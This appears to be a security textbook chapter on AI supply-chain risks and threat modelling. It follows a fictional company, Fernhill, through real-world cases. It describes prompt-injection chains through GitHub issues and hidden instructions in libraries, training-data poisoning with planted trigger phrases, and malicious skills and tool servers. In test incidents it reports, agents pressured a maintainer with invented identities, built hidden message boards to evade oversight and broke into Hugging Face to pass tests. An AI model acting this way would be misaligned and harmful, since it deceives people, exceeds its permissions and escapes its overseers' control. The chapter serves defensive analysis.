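Developer tools also come from suppliers, and they run on laptops where engineers are already logged in. On 29 October 2026 Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX, served a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from its own marketplace. CNA reports that this lasted from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, roughly 11 hours. Cursor said that at most 5,000 users were affected and that Anthropic had not developed the altered version.

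Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports, based on an analysis by the security company Phorion, that the extension looked like the normal one but also tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the computer later. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of settings that looked like passwords and keys. Cursor said the remote login would have failed on most Mac and Windows computers because it needed administrator rights, but Phorion warns that Macs with remote login already enabled were exposed. Removing the extension does not remove the backdoor, so Cursor advised affected users to consider rebuilding their machines.

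Neither Cursor's reported statements nor Phorion's analysis explains how the attacker replaced the listing. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which would fit a break-in there but would also be a sensible precaution whatever the cause. Phorion said it found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace that other editors also use, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX served it. If Phorion is right, users of other editors may have installed the package, in which case the figure of 5,000 is too low. There is no public count of the computers the attacker logged in to.

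Sharma pointed out that checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because the listing was genuine. He recommends watching for behaviour that makes no sense for the software, such as an editor extension adding login keys. Fernhill turns off automatic updates for extensions and keeps an approved list.

### Model files and model hubs

Until recently, most people shared models in a format based on pickle, Python's way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a malicious author can add instructions that run other code. A researcher who loads such a file may therefore unknowingly give a stranger's program access to the training machine.

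JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024). Protect AI, a security company that scans the site, had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most of these issues are unlikely to be attacks, since a scanner also flags harmless files that use risky functions. The figures are a better measure of how common the risky format is than of how many criminals use it.

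Loading model files has become safer since then. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of their layout, so loading a safetensors file runs no code from it. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, has blocked arbitrary code in model files by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Three months later, its maintainers disclosed that the same protection could fail in older versions, so teams that had turned it on manually still had to upgrade. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it, even when the weights are in a safe format.

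Hubs identify a model by an account name and a model name, which attackers can also exploit. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an author deletes an account, somebody else can sometimes register the same name. Software that still refers to the old name then downloads the new owner's files. The researchers used this to run code in Google's and Microsoft's cloud AI services, and found the same weakness in thousands of open-source projects. Google then began scanning daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer existed.

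An attacker can use a lookalike name without waiting for an account to be deleted. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in October the altered LiteLLM workflow took its code from "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI". Fernhill downloads a model once, records its fingerprint and keeps a copy in its own storage. This also protects Fernhill if an intruder gets into the hub, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

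### Poisoned training data

Poisoned data reaches a company inside a dataset or a finished model and contains no code for a scanner to find. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase.

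About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The planted text was about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. One hundred documents did not work reliably. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained existing models further, as Fernhill does.

The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. A subtler one, such as writing insecure code, may take more documents. The models were much smaller than today's frontier models, and further training on clean data weakened the effect. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

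Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images. A fingerprint for each image would expose the change, but it would also reject images that somebody had merely resized.

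Fernhill's training data comes partly from emails, so any customer can contribute to it. Suppose it has 200,000 conversations and an attacker has planted 250. A researcher who reads 400 at random has a (1 − 250/200,000)⁴⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of seeing none of the planted ones, so reading samples is a weak check. Fernhill limits how many conversations from one sender can enter the training data and looks for unusual phrases that recur across senders. The model Fernhill downloaded is harder to check, since strangers chose its training data and a test without the trigger phrase will show normal behaviour.

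### Skills and tool servers

AI agents have introduced new kinds of supplier. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A malicious skill can cause harm through its scripts, as a malicious package can, or through its text, as an email containing prompt injection can.

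Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. It traced 335 of these to one campaign, so the 12% reflects a single attacker on an open marketplace more than a general rate. ClawHub later began scanning uploads for malware, but such scans look for known harmful code and may miss an instruction written in ordinary English.

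In September 2025 Koi Security reported a malicious tool server on npm that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first fifteen versions worked as described. The next one also sent a copy of every message to the package's author, who had no connection with Postmark. People downloaded the package 1,643 times before it disappeared from npm. A company that reviewed the first version and then allowed updates would have approved the package and later run the harmful version without reviewing it.

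A tool server hosted by a third party can change without Fernhill downloading anything, so no fingerprint Fernhill keeps would reveal the change. Fernhill's delivery tool therefore receives only an order number and a postcode, and the assistant treats the tool's answers as untrusted text.

### What each defence proves

The simplest protection is to have fewer suppliers. In May 2026 TeamPCP published a version of Mistral's Python package that Mistral had not released. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack says LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. The three 2026 cases show which defences would have worked against attacks through suppliers a company needs.

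| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Yes | Yes | Only with automatic updates off |
| Wait seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the signature | LiteLLM began signing images only afterwards | No, the signature was valid | Unknown |
| Check the source in the build record | No build record for a direct upload | Yes, for container images | Unknown |
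| Compare the package with public source | Yes | Yes | Difficult, because the normal code is hard to read too |
| Keep a component list | Only to find affected systems | Only to find affected systems | No, if the list covers products and not laptops |

Fixing a version, also called pinning, stops a build from picking up new releases automatically. Suppose Fernhill's build takes the newest LiteLLM every time and runs 20 times a day, once every 72 minutes. A bad release that is available for 40 minutes, as in March, has a 40/72 chance, or about 56%, of reaching a build. One that is available for 104 minutes, as in October, is certain to reach one. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected in March because its builders had pinned their packages.

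Pinning a package to a version number gives weak protection if somebody can change which file that number refers to. Trivy's tags were moved in this way, and in October the LiteLLM image labelled "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build. A pin should name the file's fingerprint, although a match does not show that the original file was safe. Pins should also cover indirect packages, because SOCRadar notes that several popular agent frameworks brought in LiteLLM in March without the user asking for it.

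Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. Seven days would have been enough in all three cases, but not for the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, which went undetected for about five weeks in 2024 until an engineer investigated a slow login. Security companies now scan new packages within minutes, so discovery depends less on an early user becoming a victim, although that is how the March malware was found.

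Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its worst vulnerabilities to private customers first, because it believes attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack before others have upgraded. A customer who waits a week to upgrade gives attackers another week to exploit the vulnerability. Fernhill lets a platform engineer approve an urgent fix early, but only after comparing the package with its source, because an attacker can label a malicious package as a security update.

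A valid signature shows only that whoever controlled the key or the release process approved this exact file, and in October that was the attacker. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, recommends publishing only through a workflow with no stored token, and says a compromised developer account then cannot publish a malicious package. LiteLLM had moved to that arrangement after March, but an attacker using stolen developer accounts still published one. The arrangement does prevent the March attack, in which a thief uploaded from outside the workflow. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and says it has signed releases without a stored key since November. That leaves no key to steal, but it would not stop somebody who can change the workflow.

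A provenance record is more useful if the customer checks the source it names as well as its signature. The record for LiteLLM's October container image named the lookalike repository as its source. Checking only the signature would have let the image through, but a rule that accepts only the real repository would have rejected it. A rule about the source would still have accepted the harmful TanStack packages, because their records named the right project. It also helps to compare the package with the public source. In October the source on GitHub was clean and the extra files existed only in the package. This comparison takes more work for compiled packages, whose contents never match the source line by line.

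Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model signing tool in April 2025. A signature lets Fernhill confirm that the model it loads is the one the publisher signed. This protects against altered downloads and impersonated accounts if Fernhill knows whose signature to expect. The signature doesn't verify what the model learned, so a publisher could unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

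A software bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, added machine-learning models and datasets in 2023. The list does not show that any component is safe, and it usually omits tools that don't ship with the product. For example, a complete list of LiteLLM's components in March would not have included Trivy, because Trivy was not shipped with LiteLLM.

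The list is most useful after an attack. In October the malware ran every time Python started, and Python's usual command for checking a version starts Python. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM therefore told users not to begin with that command. A company with an up-to-date list could find the affected systems without accessing them. Fernhill stores its list next to the supplier table, whose "credentials within reach" column shows the identity manager which keys to replace first.

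## AI agents with repository access

A given version of a package contains the same code every time it runs, but an AI agent chooses its actions as it works, partly from the text it finds along the way. Fernhill's team therefore cannot list in advance everything its agents will do, but it can list what they are able to do. The team treats each agent as a principal, like an employee or a service account, and asks whose text the agent can read, what it can do, and what its environment contains.

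The agent's surroundings are the things it can reach from where it runs that nobody meant to give it access to, such as a shared cache, files left by an earlier job, or an engineer's logged-in accounts.

| Agent | Whose text it reads | What it can do | What its surroundings hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent, as Fernhill first set it up | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run commands on its runner, label issues | A cache that the release workflow restores |
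| Coding agent, as the engineers proposed it | Engineers, authors of packages, anyone whose issue it works on | Edit code, run tests, push branches | The engineer's accounts, and any files on her laptop |
| Customer assistant | Customers | Look up orders, request refunds | The delivery company's tool server |

Each answer for the triage agent looks tolerable alone, since strangers have always been able to write issues, many programs run commands, and most projects use a cache. Together, the answers gave anyone with a GitHub account a route to the publishing token. Changing any one of them closes the route, so the team can choose the easiest change. Fernhill took away the agent's ability to run commands, because an agent that sorts issues has to read them.

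Read access can also be harmful if the agent can publish what it reads. Suppose the triage agent could read the private training repository and reply to issues in public. A stranger could then ask it for the contents of a file, and the agent could leak them without changing the repository.

### Cline: from an issue to an unauthorised release

Cline's issue-sorting agent is the best-documented example of an outsider's text putting a company's releases at risk. Four boundaries should have separated an issue filed by a stranger from the software that Cline's users install.

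The boundary between text and instructions failed because the workflow put each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. No boundary existed between instructions and commands, since the agent could run any command on its runner. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on Cline's machine. The shared cache then connected the triage job to the nightly release job.

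The last boundary was between nightly builds and production releases. In *Clinejection*, his account of the flaw he reported, Adnan Khan explains that Cline kept separate credentials for its nightly builds. But the marketplaces for editor extensions tie a credential to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm the nightly and production versions shared a package name. A nightly credential could therefore publish a production release. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a stolen token could bypass that step by uploading directly.

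Nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Rizwan describes how an attacker could have taken it. Khan, who tested the flaw only on his own copy of the repository, noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He considers the triage agent the most obvious way in but does not claim to know. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also uses the word "reportedly" in its description. If those failures mark the theft, it happened about a month after Khan's private report of 1 January and a week before he published anything, so a prompt reply would probably have prevented it.

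On 10 February, the day after Khan went public, an anonymous person told him that they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token. But the npm token still worked, and six days later somebody used it to publish the unauthorised version.

The usual figure for the damage from the compromised Cline package, about 4,000, is probably a count of downloads, many of them by automated builds, so the number of affected developers is likely to be lower. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, by the security vendor grith, treats the figure as a number of computers, while Cline's account gives no figure. One report in the AI Incident Database puts the package's downloads at about 90,000 a week, so about 4,300 would be normal in the eight hours that the compromised version was available.

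Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors was not affected. It had its own repository and publishing credentials, so it could not be reached through the triage agent.

### The issue labeller at OpenAI

In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi described a similar path at OpenAI in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, published with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to suggest labels for new issues in Codex's own public repository. Worty and Madder report that Depi's customers saw the warning first and took it for a false alarm because they could not believe Codex would have such a flaw.

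Unlike Cline, OpenAI ran its agent in a sandbox, which restricted its access to files, programs and network connections. The agent did not receive the job's GitHub tokens, but the program that managed the job kept them in memory on the same machine. In tests, the researchers escaped the sandbox and read the tokens. The rest of the attack route went through a cache to a build job and then to the release process. The release process used short-lived credentials, so an attacker who controlled it would not have needed to steal a publishing token.

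Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them take control of the publishing pipeline for OpenAI's official package. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, is more cautious because Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, with a looser sandbox setting than the read-only one in OpenAI's public configuration. GitHub had also restricted cache writes in June, which may have blocked the middle of the attack path. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the package.

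| Boundary | Cline | OpenAI's issue labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's text and the agent's instructions | None | None |
| The agent and its machine | None | A sandbox, which researchers escaped under looser settings |
| The issue job and the release process | A shared cache, since removed | A shared cache, perhaps already blocked by GitHub |
| The release process and the public | A permanent token that Cline thought it had revoked | Short-lived credentials |
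| Outcome | An unauthorised release | No known misuse |

The sandbox is the main difference, and it made the attack much harder, but it left the tokens on the same machine as an agent that read strangers' text. OpenAI's repair removed the problem more completely by replacing the agent with a request to a model that cannot run commands. The most a stranger's text can now do is mislead the model into choosing the wrong label.

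Other projects have made the same mistake. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found flaws in workflows built on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents, and found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. In a Codex workflow that looked for duplicate issues, one run of the agent could leave a file that influenced the next run. The vendors have issued fixes, but updating a tool does not change the permissions a project gave its workflow.

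### How often planted instructions work

Fernhill would like to record in its threat register a single number for how often a model obeys instructions in a stranger's text. The published demonstrations are more useful for showing that an attack can work than for estimating how often it will. Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, followed his planted instruction in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made. In July 2026 Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute built an attack that worked against newer models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the affected tools and models as Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

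A skilled researcher who keeps adjusting an attack until it works will report a success, even if the model ignored many earlier versions. An attack's success rate also depends on how the agent receives the text and what else its prompt contains. The rate for a bug report in Cline's workflow would not apply to customers' emails at Fernhill, and models released since these tests may resist attacks better or worse.

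Fernhill therefore measures its own rate. In a private copy of the application repository, the facilitator files 300 issues that each contain a harmless instruction, such as adding a particular label, and counts how often the agent obeys. Even if it never does, the true rate could still be about 1%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 trials.

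An attacker can also make 300 attempts. If each one independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A perfect test score therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the test did. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures, and GitHub might suspend an account that files hundreds of issues. Still, Fernhill's team concludes that a more resistant model is worth paying for, but that a low attack success rate should not be the only protection for the publishing token.

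The AI Now attack also weakens a common safeguard. Both coding agents have a mode in which they run commands they judge safe and ask a person about the rest. The researchers hid text in an open-source library that made a harmful script look like a routine part of the project's security checks, so the agent ran it without asking. The same text can mislead both the agent and the check on its commands. Fernhill turns this mode off whenever an agent examines code from outside the company.

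### Agents that exceed their instructions unprompted

Two incidents in July 2026 suggest that some agents can go wrong without reading any text from strangers, in which case removing that text would not make them safe. However, both incidents happened during tests of how well models attack computer systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a security challenge for agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an unrelated open-source project. It used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor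 a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted model for security work, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (21%). The other two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs (3%). It would be wrong to treat these percentages as the models' natural rates of misbehaviour. The Hacker News points out that the Institute's report does not establish that the two models worked under matching conditions. The runs also affected one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

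The Institute had turned off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access open to measure what the models could do at full strength. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The Institute doubts this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went too far in runs with correct instructions. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people because it assumed trained models would not need to be told. It is still unclear whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and the Institute knows of no similar behaviour outside tests.

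The break-in at Hugging Face involved many more agents. OpenAI was testing how well models, including an internal research model it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no permission to use the internet, and most were supposed to work alone. They exchanged messages through a package server that OpenAI ran for them, reached the internet through it, and eventually entered Hugging Face's systems in search of material that would help them pass the tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

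Difficult tasks seem to have contributed here too. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that the test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the scoring program to reject it, and kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain.

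People noticed too slowly in both cases. The Institute's agents began acting outside the test on 25 July, and a general security alert detected them on 28 July. At OpenAI, the first message appeared on the package server on 12 May, and a team saw signs of the messages later that month. The people who handled a related security incident in July did not know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the server, and the agents set up a new message board on it within days. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first message.

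OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test, and the model that did most of the damage was not available to the public. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data, so the behaviour was not confined to one experimental model.

Fernhill's coding agent will fix bugs, and nobody will ask it to attack anything. These tests show that an agent facing a task it can't finish may look for a way around the problem, but they cannot show how often an agent like Fernhill's would exceed its instructions. Such tasks come up at ordinary companies. If a test fails because a password has expired, the agent might search the machine for another one. Fernhill instructs the agent to stop and report when it lacks a permission, and ends any task that runs for more than two hours.

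Because an agent can misbehave without being prompted by an outsider's text, Fernhill cannot rely on filtering what agents read. It limits what every agent can do and access, including agents that read only the work of trusted staff. Given the tests, the team also has a new kind of outsider to consider, because a helpful pull request from an unfamiliar account may come from another organisation's agent.

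### Permissions for Fernhill's agents

The identity manager and the build engineer write down the same five rules for both agents.

| Rule | Triage agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | New issues and the list of labels | The application repository and a list of approved websites |
| Writing | Nothing; a small program applies the suggested label if it is on the list | Its own branches in the application repository |
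| Surroundings | No tools and no machine of its own | A new machine for each task, with no caches or secrets |
| Identity | Its own account | Its own account, with a token that expires when the task ends |
| Approval | Unnecessary for a label | One engineer to merge, and a named person to release |

Agents start with read-only access, and an engineer has to give a reason for anything more. The coding agent needs to write, so the build engineer limits where it can do so and withholds permission to change workflow files. Because the agent can still edit the scripts that those workflows run, tests on its branches get a read-only token and no secrets, the same restrictions as tests on a stranger's pull request.

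The agent also needs packages to run the tests. OpenAI's package server accepted files from agents and could fetch from the internet, and both abilities helped the agents in July. Fernhill's machines therefore download from a mirror, a local copy of approved packages that the agent can read but not write to. The mirror has no general internet connection that the agent could use.

Giving the coding agent its own account settles the question that had delayed Fernhill's diagram. Two cases involving Codex show what an agent can expose when it uses someone else's account. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes a flaw that could let an attacker steal the GitHub token that Codex used on a person's behalf. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI's Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) reports that researchers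 started from an image uploaded to a web forum and reached one of OpenAI's internal repositories through a connected Codex account.

A separate account for the agent creates a new gap, however. Ordinarily an engineer cannot approve her own pull request. If she asks the agent to write the change, GitHub records the agent as its author, so she can approve it and merge any change she likes without a second person. An intruder would then need one stolen account instead of two. The chance that an intruder could get a change merged, which the team put at 3.6% a year for its 30 product engineers, would return to 26%. Fernhill therefore requires approval from somebody other than the engineer who started the task, and records her name in the pull request so that the merge check can compare it with the approver's.

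How well human approval protects a repository also depends on what the approver can see. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, on Khan's website, describes an attack on GitHub's coding agent in which an outsider hid instructions in a feature request. The maintainer who assigned the request to the agent could not see the instructions, even by downloading the raw text. Approval at the start of a task is therefore weak protection, and reviewers also have to check what the agent produced.

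Reviewers cannot safely rely on the agent's own summary of its changes. In a test described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a harmful package wrote a new instruction file telling Codex to add an unwanted delay to the program and leave it out of the pull request's summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of installing a harmful package. The attacker did already have code running on the machine, but that code would normally disappear with the machine, while a change that reviewers accept stays in the product. Fernhill's reviewers read the changed lines before the summary, and the build rejects any task in which an instruction file changed without its owner's approval.

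The rules rely heavily on reviewers. An agent can follow every rule and still write code with a subtle flaw, which the reviewer may miss.

### What the restrictions cost

Few companies have published measurements of how much usefulness they lose to such limits. Cline removed its triage agents and promised that any replacement would be read-only and unable to run commands, but Rizwan gives no figure for the help its maintainers lost. The trade is more visible in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reduces the risk of prompt injection by limiting or switching off features such as live browsing and file downloads. Users who gave up these features were still exposed to a bypass that Check Point researchers found and OpenAI has since fixed, as TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports.

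Fernhill makes its own estimate, using invented figures that it will replace after a trial. If the coding agent opens 50 pull requests a week and each saves an engineer 40 minutes, it saves about 33 hours a week. Reviewing each pull request for 12 minutes takes ten of those hours. Skipping reviews would recover that time but remove the main check on everything the agent writes. Growth is a bigger worry, because at 200 pull requests a week reviewers would need 40 hours and would start to skim. Fernhill limits the agent to ten open pull requests at a time so that it cannot get far ahead of its reviewers.

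Starting each task on a clean machine without a cache adds perhaps five minutes, or about four hours a week for 50 tasks. An engineer can do other work during the wait.

Some of the losses are harder to measure in hours. The agent cannot repair a broken release workflow, although it might do this well. It also can't look at a real customer's order to find out why a refund failed, so an engineer has to make up a similar one. Each of these limits will lead to requests for an exception, usually from somebody in a hurry. The identity manager grants exceptions for one task at a time and repeats the three questions before each. Letting the agent read real orders, for example, would expose it to text that customers wrote and put their addresses on a machine that can reach the internet. For that task she would cut the machine off from everything except the repository.

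## Checking the threat list against standard methods, and what they miss for models

Fernhill's threat register now has entries from the asset list, the permission map, the supplier table and the review of agents. The facilitator wants to know how much of it the team would have found with STRIDE alone. She tests STRIDE on the triage agent as Fernhill first set it up, when it could run commands and shared a cache with the release workflow. The team already knows that a stranger could have reached the publishing token through that agent, so she can check the results against that known threat.

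### STRIDE on the triage agent

A product engineer who missed the earlier sessions and has never worked with language models goes first. His diagram shows the public as a rectangle, the agent as a circle and the application repository as a pair of lines, with one arrow for issues and one for labels. Under the rules of Hernan and colleagues, this diagram produces 17 items: six for the agent, two for the public, three for the repository and three for each arrow. The build engineer, who has read about Cline, then works through the same items.

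| Category | Product engineer's entry | Build engineer's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody opens an issue from an account named like a Fernhill engineer's | An issue claims to quote the head of security, and the agent cannot check |
| Tampering | The author edits an issue after the agent has labelled it | Text in an issue changes what the agent does |
| Repudiation | An engineer uses the agent's account and denies it | The log omits the text that led to each action |
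| Information disclosure | The agent's token appears in a public log | A stranger's text leads the agent to reveal the token |
| Denial of service | Thousands of junk issues use up the month's budget | One issue sends the agent on an endless search |
| Elevation of privilege | A thief steals the token and can apply labels | Anybody who can open an issue can run commands |

The product engineer's entries are worth keeping, because a spoofed author and a leaked token are real threats and both are easy to deal with. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes STRIDE as useful for novices, and he found these threats in an hour. But when he asked whether anybody could gain extra rights, he concluded from the diagram that only the workflow could make the agent run a command. He would have needed to know about prompt injection to see that an issue could do this too.

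Neither engineer has found the path to the publishing token yet, because the diagram omits the cache. When the build engineer adds it as a data store, with an arrow from the triage agent and another to the release workflow, the threat list grows by nine items. One of them is tampering with the cache, which leads directly to the token. The cache fits a pattern in Microsoft's guidance on AI applications, which reports that many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

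### Shostack's case for the existing methods

So part of the problem was a poor diagram, which is roughly what Adam Shostack would expect. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) writes that data-flow diagrams need no extension to show language models or the servers that give them tools. But he says the STRIDE checklist may not always cover threats particular to language models, and he offers a second list of eight threats for those parts of a system. In a 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he had acknowledged that analysts without special training would probably not discover perturbation attacks using STRIDE. In these attacks, small changes to an input make a model misread it.

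The symbol used for a model affects which threats analysts consider. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, criticise earlier studies for drawing the model as a rectangle, the symbol for an outside party. STRIDE applies only spoofing and repudiation to rectangles, so those analysts had no reason to consider tampering with the model or stealing it. Jaal and Bahsi drew the store of finished models as a data store, and data preparation, training, tuning and monitoring as processes, which brings the missing threats back into the analysis.

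The best evidence for Shostack's view comes from OpenClaw, the open-source agent, which received 470 security advisories (public notices of flaws) between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the part of the system at fault. The gateway that connects OpenClaw's components had 121, and the adapters for messaging services had 119. A recurring flaw in the adapters was identifying senders by details the senders could change, which allows ordinary spoofing. Only 11 advisories (2.3%) concerned the text the model reads.

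The 2.3% figure does not show how serious prompt injection is. An advisory usually describes something a developer can patch, and no patch stops a model from following instructions in its input, so researchers have less reason to file one. The figures also count flaws, not damage. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that worked entirely through the text the model read, so it never triggered OpenClaw's checks on commands. They also found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together led from a model's tool call to running code on the user's computer. A team going through a diagram one element at a time would have recorded the three flaws separately and might have fixed the one that mattered least.

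The evidence therefore supports Shostack on the diagram and on most flaws in the software around a model, but five difficulties remain with the model itself.

### Text that is both data and instruction

A language model does not firmly separate data from instructions, because it receives the system prompt, the engineer's request and the stranger's issue as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The trust boundary between the public and the triage agent shows where untrusted text enters, but no check there can reliably remove the instructions from that text and let the information through.

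The threat also has no obvious place in STRIDE. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, while Fernhill's build engineer treated its worst result as elevation of privilege. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that manipulating what a model reads is an attack stage with no equivalent in ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attack techniques.

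The filing problem is minor, because Shostack means his list as a set of prompts for finding threats and warns that a specific threat may not fit any heading. The better answer to the boundary problem is to draw the boundary on the other side of the model, as Fernhill did between the assistant and the refund function. If a team treats all model output as though the least trusted author of the model's input had written it, the usual methods apply again. Shostack imagines a model that processes expense claims and receives one containing a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve extravagant expenses. He expects a 2026 model with no other controls to pay. A spending limit outside the model would block the claim.

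This works well for the triage agent, since a program can compare its output with a list of labels. It works less well for the coding agent, because nobody can list in advance all the code it should be allowed to write.

### No full specification of correct behaviour

To detect tampering, a team needs to know what the untampered file or model should be like. A reviewer can read a changed workflow file, and a team can find a changed weight file by comparing fingerprints. Neither check helps if somebody influenced the training data, because the weights would still be exactly what the training run produced. To detect that influence from the model's behaviour, Fernhill would need to know the right answer to every issue anybody might write.

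Suppose Fernhill tests a labelling model on 1,000 past issues and it gets 940 right. If somebody then trains the model to mark any issue that names a certain package as "not urgent", and none of the test issues names that package, it still gets 940. If five do, its score falls to 935 at worst, which looks like the normal difference between two training runs. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred planted documents could be enough to teach a model this behaviour.

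Ordinary software lacks a complete specification too, and the backdoor in XZ Utils got through the usual tests. Defenders of STRIDE can also say that the tampering happened earlier, when somebody put the documents into the dataset, and that a team that had included the training data in its diagram would have asked about it. The 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog suggests questions for that stage, such as how the team would know if somebody had poisoned the data and what it will do before accepting a new source. These questions are useful for the conversations that Fernhill collects itself, but they don't help with the model it downloaded, so Fernhill has to record the threat to that model as one it cannot rule out.

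### Defences that work at a rate

A bug-free permission check refuses every unauthorised request, so a register can reasonably describe the threat as "mitigated". But Shostack writes that the best available defences for language models are probabilistic. If Fernhill enters "mitigated: filter for hidden instructions", a reader cannot tell whether the filter stops half of them or nearly all.

The missing number matters more when a second filter is added. Suppose one filter stops 90% of planted instructions and the other stops 80%. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, get past both. If every text that fools the better filter also fools the weaker one, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. A register would not show the difference.

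*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports that MCP-Guard, a three-stage defence for agents that use tool servers, achieved 89.63% accuracy. Accuracy counts both missed attacks and false alarms as errors, so a company cannot tell from this figure how many attacks will succeed.

Security engineers have long accepted defences that can fail by chance, such as a six-digit login code, which a thief has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing on each try. They can calculate that chance from the length of the code and limit the number of guesses. With a model, though, a team knows only how the model performed against the attacks that somebody tried, and both the model and the attacks change. Fernhill therefore adds four fields to any response that depends on a model's behaviour: the rate, the number of trials, the model version, and whether the tester could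 adjust the attack after each failure.

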